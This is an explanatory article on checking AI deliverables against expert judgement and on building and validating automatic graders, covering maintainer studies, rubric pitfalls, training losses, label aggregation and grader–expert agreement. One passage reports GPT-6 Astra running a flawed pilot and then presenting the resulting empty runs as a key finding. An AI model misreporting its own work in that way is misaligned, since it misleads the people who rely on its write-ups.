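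A client may also accept work that is not what it appears to be. One brief asked for a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking image, but the 3D model that the image was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would not notice the problem until a builder needed the model. Evaluators in the original study spent an average of 11.4 minutes on a project, about a tenth of GDPval's review time. That is long enough to judge how the work would look to a client, but may be too short to check every file.

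### Would a maintainer merge it?

The maintainers of an open-source software project decide whether to accept a change, which makes them the clients for that work. METR's maintainer study covered 95 reported problems and code from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers sent maintainers only AI changes that had passed the automatic tests, and told them so. Maintainers reviewed the code as they normally would, except that they ignored missing tests. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready.

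The researchers corrected for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human-written changes, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test results. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers' estimates of progress help separate unacceptable work from work that only needs a finishing touch. On average they put the human-written changes about 90% of the way to being ready, yet they turned down nearly a third of them, so many of those refusals must have been over small things. When the researchers counted any change more than 80% of the way there as a success, the AI changes still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests, so many of them evidently needed more than minor fixes.

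METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave the remaining work in minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of a set of larger programming problems. The researchers reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one. Fixing the model's change therefore saves time if a person would need a day to write it, but not if they would need half an hour. The models in both METR studies are now old, but repair time is still a helpful measure because it can directly replace H in the formula.

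### High scores that don't settle the matter

A rubric score can also make work look more usable than it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Their rubrics listed what Epoch expects of an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or returned all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

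In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, no matter how many other rubric items the write-up met.

A model can abruptly become useful for a task once its output meets the employer's standard. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on the remaining tasks. A less particular employer might have accepted some of the work.

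People who are useful at work can also get low scores. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a Mercor study in which 12 licensed accountants did simplified versions of tasks from an AI test. They had to find figures in a company's files and produce a table of results. The accountants had about five and a half years' experience and are presumably useful to their employers, but they averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

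Part of the explanation is that the task writers had originally set out to defeat AI models, so the files contained traps, and a single overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Barton concludes that the results don't make accountants replaceable, because the tasks left out client communication and other less structured work. In the study, each rubric criterion met cost $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for the accountants. These figures exclude the cost of checking Claude's work, which used up most of the savings in GDPval's estimate.

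Mercor had wanted to measure how much AI helped the accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to measure help directly. In a pilot, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a model, and researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. These hours included time spent writing requests, checking results and making repairs, so the researchers didn't have to estimate these separately.

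The pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it doesn't show how much either saves compared with working without AI. It also relied on a result that a computer can time. To run the same experiment with contract memos, METR would need lawyers to decide when two memos were equally good.

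## How are expert judgements turned into an automatic grader?

The main ways to build an automatic grader differ in how much of the experts' judgement somebody has to put into words. They range from a prompt that spells out the experts' criteria to a model trained only on their verdicts.

### Expert criteria in a prompt

The simplest prompted grader receives the request, the deliverable and the experts' criteria. It needs the experts' verdicts only for testing. It can apply the written criteria and what the model already knows about contract law, but not a preference that nobody mentioned, such as one for memos that open with the answer.

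*BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' performance on tasks to estimate how long the tasks take people, had Gemini 3 Pro score GDPval deliverables from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 4 as success. Gemini was not given the human expert's deliverable, so its scores are at best a rough substitute for GDPval's comparisons.

More detailed instructions help with some qualities and not others. Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions as their physicians. It agreed with the physicians more on correctness when grading sentence by sentence, and more on relevance when grading the whole answer. The physicians' agreement with one another followed the same pattern.

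A language model can also help write the criteria. In *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri describe a grader for workplace training material at Amazon. They interviewed learning designers and collected their comments on AI drafts. Claude Sonnet 4 turned each theme in the comments into a definition, a scoring scale and examples, then applied the scale to new material. The developers compare its scores with experts' scores, look for patterns in the disagreements, revise the criteria and repeat until agreement is high enough. They published results only for the first round, in which the grader's scores had a weak correlation of 0.31 with 60 expert ratings of 13 samples. They don't show how much the revisions improved it.

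### Worked examples

A developer can use *few-shot prompting*, which needs perhaps five to twenty deliverables added to the prompt with the experts' verdicts. These examples can show how strict the experts are, which is hard to describe. But the prompt has room for only a few. A GDPval task can come with up to 38 reference files, so one worked example may be longer than the deliverable the model has to grade.

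The effect of giving a grader examples varies. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) drew examples from 20 labelled answers, and agreement on ten others rose from 0.80 to 0.86. On one of the scored qualities, disagreements fell from seven to five, which could easily be chance. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), examples raised a small Qwen model's agreement with hate speech raters, who weren't necessarily experts, from 0.29 to 0.43. The best Gemini model only went from 0.50 to 0.51. It makes sense that examples help most when a model does the task poorly without them.

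### A prompt tuned on labelled cases

Developers can also have a program rewrite the grader's prompt. The program runs the grader on cases labelled by experts, proposes new wording based on the errors, and keeps that wording if agreement with the experts improves. This usually takes dozens or hundreds of labelled cases. It can find rules that the experts followed without stating them, as long as those rules can be put into words.

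Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, built such a program at LinkedIn. They used it on several graders, including some that check whether an AI assistant has correctly recorded what a recruiter wants. Three annotators labelled each case, and experts settled disagreements. On job location, the original prompt reached a kappa of only 0.035. The program wrote code to group the errors and found that phrases such as "within commutable distance" dominated them. It then added a rule that only locations stated by the recruiter count as evidence. Kappa rose to 0.76 in that run but averaged 0.48 over seven runs, so reporting only the best run would overstate how well the method works.

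A prompt tuned on a small sample can fit its quirks and do worse on new cases. Lu and colleagues split 130 employment-type cases in half, tuned a prompt on one half and tested it on the other. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.820 on the tuning half and 0.377 on the test half. GEPA, a rival program, reached 0.691 on the test half. To detect this overfitting, developers need three sets of cases: one for finding errors, one for choosing between prompts and one that they use only at the end.

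The same method can tune a rubric using examples of a preference. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), language models compared sections of published papers with sections that AI had written for the same papers. The models preferred the AI versions, and did so every time when given a rubric written by a model. The researchers then revised the rubrics on a training set of human-written sections, and models using the revised rubrics preferred the human versions on papers outside that set. But every training example labelled the human version as better, so models using these rubrics may reward signs of human authorship as well as good writing.

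### Fine-tuning on scores and comparisons

A fine-tuned *classifier* learns to output the expert's category, such as pass or fail, and a reward model learns to output a score. Neither needs written reasons, and both can learn preferences that the experts couldn't describe. However, they can also learn to rely on irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the experts' verdicts.

When the labels are scores, the developer trains the model to predict them. When they are comparisons, the usual choice is the pairwise loss, which *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses to train small reward models on tutors' replies:

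loss = −log σ(s_preferred − s_other), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here s is the score the grader gives a deliverable, and σ of the gap between the two deliverables' scores is the probability of the expert's choice under the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is small when this probability is high.

Suppose a lawyer prefers Memo A to Memo B, but the untrained grader scores A at 0.20 and B at 0.50. Training raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, which is a step size times one minus the probability the grader gave to the lawyer's choice. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.574 = 0.287.

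| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Memo A | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Score of Memo B | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Gap | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Probability that A is preferred | 43% | 57% |
| Loss | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Real training adjusts the grader's weights instead of the scores, so other memos' scores change too, which is how the grader can learn something general from one pair. If the grader had already given Memo A a probability of 95%, the scores would have moved by only 0.025.

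### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same expert labels

The most direct comparison of methods comes from medicine. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers about diagnosis and treatment. They started with Qwen3-32B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on one graphics processor, and tried three ways of fitting it to the same training cases: a prompt with five worked examples, a prompt tuned by GEPA, and *low-rank adaptation*, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

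Fine-tuning raised agreement with the physicians on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The two prompting methods raised it on some tasks and lowered it on others. Worked examples lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and the tuned prompt lowered it on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%.

The fine-tuned grader needed few labels. On the hardest rubric, fine-tuning on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% with only the published rubric, so choosing a stronger model can help more than training a weaker one. Buckley and colleagues didn't try worked examples or tuned prompts with the strongest models, so the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning beats the best possible prompt.

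Physicians had given mostly high scores, so a grader could match many of them by always guessing high. Buckley and colleagues therefore repeated the labels with rarer low and middle scores, up to five times each. Without this step, chance-corrected agreement on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although the plain agreement rate hardly changed.

In other fields, fine-tuned graders also usually do better than prompted ones. *LitBench* (2025) tests graders of creative writing, *DocReward* (2025) tests graders of document structure and style, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) studies writing preferences in more than one language.

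| Agreement with human preferences | Strongest prompted model | Best fine-tuned grader |
|---|---|---|
| *LitBench* | 73% | 78% |
| *DocReward* | 68% | 82% |
| *Beyond Correctness*, English | 69% | 82% |

These preferences don't come from professionals judging work for a client, and the prompted models date from 2025. In *LitBench* and *DocReward*, the fine-tuned grader also had an advantage because its training data was collected for the same purpose as the test.

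Training a model on a field's texts can be insufficient to make it a good grader. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a French court decision relied on a legal provision without citing it. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text, did best after fine-tuning, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only a prompt, it answered "yes" 95% of the time and scored 0.03. The researchers selected hard cases using another language model's mistakes, which probably made prompted models look worse than they would on ordinary decisions.

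### Training the critique as well as the verdict

A grader can also learn to write a critique before giving its verdict. Developers can train it on pairs of answers labelled with an expert's preference, without supplying any critiques. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), the model describes what the user needs and the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, then chooses between them. The reward is 1 if the choice matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

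Suppose the model writes eight critiques of the two memos, and five end with "A", the lawyers' majority choice. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. A simple version of the training makes the five successful critiques more likely, each with a weight of 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, and the other three less likely, each with a weight of 0.625. Over thousands of pairs, the model should learn which considerations tend to lead to the experts' verdict.

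However, the reward depends only on the verdict. A critique that favours Memo A because the client can act on it gets the same reward as one that favours it for its shorter paragraphs. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this leaves experts' written reasons unused and gives every word of the critique equal credit. It proposes a training method that also uses these reasons. That would suit datasets like GDPval's, whose graders had to justify every choice.

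Many models of this kind are trained without expert judgements. *J1* (2025) trains a model on synthetic pairs of answers, where the developers already know which answer is better, and rewards it for giving the same verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. This teaches the model to be consistent, but it doesn't teach it what a lawyer values in a memo.

It isn't clear that critiques make verdicts more accurate. In *LitBench*, a reward model that only gave scores did slightly better than the best model that reasoned first, while in *Beyond Correctness* the best grader reasoned first. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used graders to train other models, and in 12 of 16 settings the best results came from graders that gave the verdict before the critique. This may be because a weak grader that writes its critique first can make a mistake there that leads it to the wrong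 verdict. But a critique written after the verdict can't have influenced it, so a developer shouldn't treat the critique as the reason for the verdict.

A related method trains a model to write the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewarded the model when its rubric gave the higher score to the report that people preferred. The resulting rubrics picked the preferred report about 65% of the time, compared with 61% when the reward was based on another model's evaluation of the rubric. The gain is small, but a client can read the rubric and dispute it.

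### What to do with split votes

Suppose two lawyers prefer Memo A and one prefers Memo B. With a *majority label*, the developer records "A" and discards the dissent. The pairwise loss then keeps falling as the grader scores A further above B, so training pushes the grader towards certainty that A is better, even though the lawyers disagreed.

With a *soft label*, the developer records that Memo A got two thirds of the votes:

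loss = −(2/3) log σ(d) − (1/3) log σ(−d)

Here d is Memo A's score minus Memo B's. This loss is lowest at d = 0.69, where the grader gives Memo A a probability of two thirds. At d = 3, where that probability is 95%, the loss is 0.05 with the majority label and 1.05 with the soft one. Entering the three votes as three separate training examples has the same effect as the soft label. Similarly, when several physicians had scored an answer but hadn't settled on a joint score, Buckley and colleagues trained on one of their scores, chosen at random.

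Soft labels don't work with every training method. If two of three lawyers chose "A" and a model gets a reward of 1 for matching one of them picked at random, it gets the highest average reward by always answering "A". To keep the information about disagreement, the grader has to output a probability, and the reward has to depend on how close that probability is to the actual share of votes. Soft labels from three people are also noisy. If lawyers as a whole were evenly divided, a panel of three would still be unanimous 25% of the time.

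Both kinds of label give each rater the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is without an answer key. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Use the share of votes as a first estimate of the probability of each answer for every item.
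2. Treat those probabilities as the truth, and estimate how common each answer is and how often each rater gives each verdict when a particular answer is true.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose three lawyers have checked many memos for invented court cases, and the method estimates that one memo in ten contains one. Lawyer 1 catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean memos. Lawyers 2 and 3 catch only 40% and raise false alarms on 5%. On a new memo, Lawyer 1 reports an invented case and the others don't. The odds that the memo contains one are

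(0.1/0.9) × (0.90/0.02) × (0.60/0.95)² ≈ 2.0

That is a probability of about 67%, although the majority found nothing.

The Dawid–Skene method is a good choice when the question has a true answer, raters differ in skill and each has judged many of the same items. It would have added little in HealthBench, where individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. It can do harm when raters hold different standards. If Lawyer 3 consistently values completeness more than the other two do, the method will treat this as error and give Lawyer 3's votes less weight. The method also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so if Lawyers 1 and 2 learned the same wrong rule, it will treat their agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

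### Why whole tasks have to be held back

GDPval's original study had 21 AI deliverables for each task, three from each of seven models. If a developer set aside a random fifth of the deliverables for testing, each test deliverable would have about 16 others for the same task in the training data. The training data would also include the human deliverable it was compared with, because every comparison on a task uses the same one.

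The grader could then do well without judging the AI's work at all. Suppose AI wins 80% of comparisons on half of the tasks, because the human deliverables there are weak, and 20% on the others. A grader that had only memorised which side usually wins each task would be right 80% of the time in this test. It would be right half the time on tasks it had never seen, which is the accuracy that matters to someone with a new contract to review.

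In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained graders to pick the correct one of two answers to a question, then tested them on new answers to the training questions and on answers to new questions. Nearly all the graders did worse on the new questions. Most of the questions had a single right answer that a grader might have memorized, so the effect could be smaller for memos.

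Singh and colleagues trained graders on mathematics answers from older, weaker AI models, and all the graders did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on the newer answers improved accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points. A developer who plans to grade next year's systems should therefore also keep one recent system out of the training data and test the grader on it.

Buckley and colleagues were right to split their data by case, but they had only five treatment cases, so they trained on two and tested on three. Even with hundreds of scored answers, a test on three cases can't show how well the grader would do on a new case.

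Testing a grader on tasks separate from its training tasks doesn't expose a shortcut if every task contains the same clue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned graders to find the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong, and they were right at least 99.7% of the time on separate tasks. But a visible break in the records revealed the answer. When the researchers moved the break, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Prompted models had scored far lower before the change, and their accuracy fell by at most 9 points. To catch this sort of shortcut, a developer has to guess what the clue might be and change it. Buckley and colleagues, for example, retrained one grader without any AI-written answers to check whether it had just learned to reward AI style, and found no sign that it had.

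### How a grader can beat the experts it learned from

A program trained only on experts' judgements can be slightly more accurate than the experts. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality-test scores whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted that person's judgements from the test scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas' predictions correlated with those diagnoses at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' own judgements.

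The formula does better than the psychologist because it is consistent. A psychologist has a general way of weighing the scores, but tiredness, distraction or the memory of the last patient can also affect a judgement. These influences differ from case to case, so fitting a formula to many judgements averages most of them out and keeps the psychologist's general way of weighing the scores.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the psychologists' weights hardly mattered. On the same patients, formulas with random weights of the correct sign reached 0.30, equal weights reached 0.34, and a formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining the information. For graders, this suggests asking experts which criteria matter, not worrying too much about exactly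 how many points each is worth, and using real outcomes as labels where they exist.

The same effect is possible with GDPval, where experts could each reach the consensus judgement 82% of the time and still agree with one another only about 70% of the time. A grader that had learned the consensus perfectly would then match individual experts 82% of the time, more often than they match one another. But a language model has billions of weights, so it can also memorise the noise in individual judgements, which Goldberg's formulas couldn't do with only a few. Buckley and colleagues think their grader was protected from this because they trained only a small set of additional weights, for a few passes through the data.

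Errors that experts share don't average out. In the legal drafting study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers chose the better memo in 67% of comparisons, and the better memo was almost always the longer one. A grader that always picked the longer memo would have matched about 67% of their verdicts. In the follow-up with the lengths reversed, it would still have matched 56%, while picking the memo meant to be worse every time. Testing the grader against the same lawyers wouldn't reveal the problem, because some of them were apparently influenced by length too.

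Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that their grader inherits the preferences of the physicians who trained it. When it gave top marks to one doubtful diagnosis, they suspected that it had learned the physicians' leniency. They suggest retraining it on a different panel, such as specialists instead of generalists, to see whether a study's conclusions change. This comparison would reveal a preference specific to one panel, but not one shared by the whole profession.

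### Graders that open files and run code

A grader that reads only text can't tell whether a spreadsheet recalculates or a slide's title runs off the page. Developers therefore let some graders use a computer. GDPval's automatic grader works in a closed environment with Python and tools for office files, images, audio and 3D models. Patwardhan and colleagues still had to exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks. Some required internet access, and three were programming tasks in languages other than Python. Missing fonts could also make a document look different to the grader than to the experts.

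The grader in Lau and colleagues' banking test has the same software as the AI system it grades. It can open the financial model, run code on it and mark each criterion as pass or fail. It also gets a guide to the conventions that investment bankers learn in training, so rubric writers don't need to repeat them for every task. In *MKA* (2026), another test of professional work, the grader can't finish until it has given a verdict on every criterion, though it can still judge one carelessly.

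*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) improves such a grader without expert labels. One AI agent does tasks, and another inspects the files and criticises them. A third program then studies the results, searches the web for good practice and revises the instructions of one agent at a time. The method uses labelled cases only to decide when to stop and which version to keep, and a variant without them did about as well. Gao and colleagues report better grading on all four of their tests, including GDPval. This saves experts' time, but the grader can learn that lawyers prefer an early answer only if a web page mentions it.

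### JADE: expert skills and claim checks

*JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines reusable expert criteria with checks specific to each report's claims. The team, from Alibaba's international commerce division, tested the method on 150 business research questions, such as finding certified suppliers of steel tumblers.

In the first layer, experts write *skills*, which are short sets of checkpoints for one aspect of the work, such as regulatory compliance. The question determines which skills apply, and a language model turns them into a checklist of yes/no questions, so all reports on the same question are graded against the same expert standards. The experts wrote 17 skills in less than 15 person-days.

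In the second layer, a model reads the report and lists its factual claims and the conclusions that depend on them. A separate agent checks the claims on the web and scores each from 0 to 1. If a claim falls below a threshold, every conclusion that rests on it gets no credit. In one report, an exchange rate was wrong, so the argument about prices built on it scored zero. The overall score is

score = reasoning score × average claim score

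The reasoning score works like a weighted rubric, with points for meeting requirements and deductions for serious flaws. A negative score counts as zero.

For Memo B, suppose the checklist gives 10 points for the right answer about the cap, 10 for a recommendation and 5 for the notice deadline. Memo B has no recommendation, so it earns 15 of 25 points, or 60%. If its five factual claims each score 0.9, the result is 60% × 0.9, or 54%. Now suppose the memo is wrong that the contract has an exception for deliberate breach. That claim scores 0, and the average falls to 0.72. The answer about the cap depended on that claim, so only the 5 points for the deadline remain. The result is 20% × 0.72, or about 14%.

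This severity makes sense for a memo whose main conclusion rests on a false reading of the contract. But the formula sets any item that depends on a false claim to zero, so it would also, oddly, cancel a deduction that depends on one.

Five experts rated 180 reports by six AI models, which let Lin and colleagues test the layers separately:

| Grader | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| General model with a simple prompt | 0.667 |
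| With a checklist written by a model | 0.769 |
| Checklist plus claim checks | 0.786 |
| Checklist plus expert skills | 0.844 |
| Both layers | 0.858 |

Most of the gain beyond a plain checklist comes from the experts' skills. Once these are in place, the claim checks add only 0.014 to the correlation. They may still be worth having, because a correlation over 180 reports barely reflects rare but serious errors, and experts may not have checked the facts in polished reports.

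The skills don't carry over equally well to every field. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 derive medical skills from HealthBench's rubrics and compared the resulting scores with those from the physicians' own criteria. The rank correlation was only 0.228. It rose to 0.530 after they removed the worst-fitting fifth of cases, which often involved details such as exact drug doses. A physician would want a grader to check doses, so general principles can't replace criteria that specify them.

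### What "expert-aligned" and "trained" can mean

JADE is built on expert knowledge, but its judges are general models with prompts. So is the grader that Choma and colleagues call expert-calibrated, though they plan to fine-tune a model once they have enough feedback. Prompting is also the norm in healthcare, where only 11 of the 49 studies covered by *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning.

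Even a fine-tuned grader may not have been trained on expert judgements. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), another review, found that most fine-tuning used human labels, but it describes a safety grader trained on labels from GPT-4o-mini. That grader can agree with physicians no better than those labels do, except by averaging out some of the noise in them.

A prompted grader can be adequate, and it can be tested in the same way as a grader made by any other method. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a feature the company is now retiring, recommends collecting answers that experts have ranked and checking that the grader's scores put them in the same order. This is a fair test only if the developer did not use those answers to write the prompt.

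OpenAI's original GDPval paper doesn't fully explain how the company turned expert judgements into an automatic grader. Patwardhan and colleagues write that they "trained" the grader to compare deliverables in the style of professionals. The paper names the underlying model, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and lists the software installed for it, with version numbers, but doesn't give the number of expert verdicts used in training, the training method or the treatment of split votes. They built the grader for the 220 public tasks and measured its agreement with experts on those tasks, without saying whether they had kept any of them out of its training.

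## How closely do automatic graders match experts?

GDPval's automatic grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. A grader that made no mistakes would probably have scored well above 70.8%, but Patwardhan and colleagues make theirs sound almost as good as a person by describing it as "only 5%" below the human figure.

### Why "five points short" misleads

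Agreement between two experts suffers from the mistakes of both. As in the earlier calculation, suppose there are no ties and each expert independently reaches the consensus judgement with the same probability p. Agreement of 70.8% then means that p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708, so p is about 0.82. If the grader reaches the consensus with probability g, it agrees with a single expert when both are right or both are wrong:

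0.82 × g + 0.18 × (1 − g) = 0.657

This gives g ≈ 0.74.

| | Agreement with a single expert | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% |
| GDPval's grader | 66% | 74% |
| Another expert | 71% | 82% |
| Perfect grader | 82% | 100% |

On these assumptions, the grader disagrees with the consensus 26% of the time, compared with 18% for an expert. The grader is also about 16 points short of a perfect grader, rather than five.

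The least realistic assumption is that all comparisons are equally hard. At the opposite extreme, experts would be unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, which also produces 70.8% agreement. No grader could then match single experts more than 71% of the time, because any answer to an evenly split comparison matches only half of them. Real comparisons must lie between these extremes, so a perfect grader would match single experts 71% to 82% of the time, which is at least as often as experts match each other.

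The 74% is less certain. Suppose experts agree with each other 90% of the time on half of the comparisons and 52% on the other half, so that each matches the consensus 77% of the time on average. The grader's 65.7% agreement with experts would then fit a grader that matches the consensus 79% of the time on both halves, or one that matches it 85% of the time on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, which averages 68%. OpenAI would need more than three experts grading each deliverable to find out which is closer to the truth.

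Some of the 65.7% agreement may also come from one-sided results. With the verdict shares assumed earlier for GDPval (model preferred 35%, tie 12%, human preferred 53%), a program that always chose the human deliverable would score 59%. For a model that lost 85% of its comparisons and tied 5%, the same program would score about 88%. Patwardhan and colleagues found lower agreement for capable OpenAI models, possibly because the grader is also an OpenAI model and favours its own family. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well the grader would judge OpenAI's next model.

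### Verdicts on whole pieces of work

The gap between automatic graders and experts was wider in 2024. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For 25 questions in each field, both GPT-4 and the experts were asked which of two AI answers was better.

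| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by only four percentage points, the equivalent of one more matching verdict out of 25. The explanations are more informative than the totals. GPT-4 tended to treat detailed answers as clear, while the experts wanted short, plain answers that a client could understand. GPT-4 also failed to flag advice that the experts considered dangerous. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms.

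A newer model than GPT-4 also had trouble grading legal work. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini repeat the lawyers' comparisons and rubric scoring. They then checked how closely each model's ranking of the three versions of a task matched the lawyers'.

| Average rank correlation with lawyers | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.375 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.611 | 0.242 |

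GPT-5.4's average correlation of 0.375 is poor. A grader whose only mistake on each task was to swap two neighbouring versions would average 0.5. The smaller model's lead may be luck, because with only 30 tasks and three versions of each, the average correlation for a grader that ordered the versions at random would have a standard error of about 0.13.

GPT-5.4's single verdicts were no worse than a lawyer's. In a separate check, it preferred the excellent version to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. Lawyers picked the better version in 67% of comparisons. But pooling verdicts helped the lawyers far more, probably because different lawyers make different mistakes, which largely cancel out over 17 comparisons. One model asked 17 times is likely to repeat its mistake, so running a mediocre grader more often won't make it as accurate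 as a good panel.

When GPT-5.4 graded with rubrics, it gave the better versions more points for meeting criteria, but its deductions cancelled the gain, perhaps because longer memos contain more to object to. Ignoring deductions brought GPT-5.4's ordering much closer to the intended one but made little difference to the lawyers' ordering.

Some automatic graders give a single score instead of choosing between two outputs. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested such graders on four collections of expert-scored work in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND. The figures below are the graders' average errors against the experts' scores, adjusted to make different scales comparable.

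| Work | GPT-4.1 with a rubric | Nonexperts |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| Answers to specialised biology questions | 0.120 | 0.187 |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 0.038 | Not tested |
| AI responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | Not tested |

An error of 0.134 is roughly two thirds of a point on the essays' scale of 1 to 6. The nonexperts were three administrative assistants, who graded the essays, and three research assistants, who graded the biology. GPT-4.1 was at least as accurate as they were, but that doesn't show it could replace an expert. To show that, Dev and colleagues would need to know how much one expert's scores differ from another's. The models they tested are now old, so current graders may do better.

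More elaborate methods usually did no better than a plain rubric, and sometimes did much worse. An automatically optimised prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's error on the essays from 0.128 to 0.319. Dev and colleagues had optimised the prompt on synthetic examples, and they suspect it fitted quirks of those examples. LinkedIn's prompt-tuning program, which used cases labelled by people, did improve its graders.

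A grader can judge whole pieces of work better if it has an expert's plan to compare them with. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system at Google that answers questions about places, such as how long people in Sierra Leone must travel to reach emergency obstetric care. Three experts independently wrote a plan for answering each question, and a language model merged their plans. The grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then judged whether the system's analysis was as useful as the one in the merged plan, even if it used different data or tools.

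Three experts rated 69 of these analyses as good, partial or poor without seeing the grader's scores. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 among the experts and 0.57 with the grader added as a fourth rater. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.59 between pairs of experts, and from 0.55 to 0.64 between the grader and each expert. These results suggest that the grader agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another.

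The study's design made it easier for the grader to agree with the experts. The grader's score for each analysis was an average over three runs, while each expert rated the analysis once. Slonim and colleagues also picked analyses from across the grader's range of scores, and agreement is easier when quality varies widely. An alpha of 0.56 is low by the usual convention, so matching these experts is a modest achievement.

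### Verdicts on single criteria

Agreement is much higher when the criterion states the correct answer. For *MKA*, Google DeepMind's test of professional work with drawings, charts and other visual material, three experts checked deliverables from 50 tasks against criteria that mostly specify a value, a tolerance or a required item. The experts agreed with one another on 99.8% of verdicts. The automatic grader, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with them on 96.2%, and its agreement score after correcting for chance was 0.91.

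That gap of 3.6 points is smaller than GDPval's, but almost all of it is grader error, because the experts hardly ever disagreed. The grader disagreed with an expert nearly 20 times as often as another expert did. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most had passed. Some of the wrong passes came from leniency, as when the grader accepted a deliverable that mentioned the right value but settled on a different one. A wrong pass would harm a client who relies on the deliverable more than a wrong fail would.

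This check covered only the more heavily weighted criteria and excluded some easy passes, so the result may not hold for minor formatting rules.

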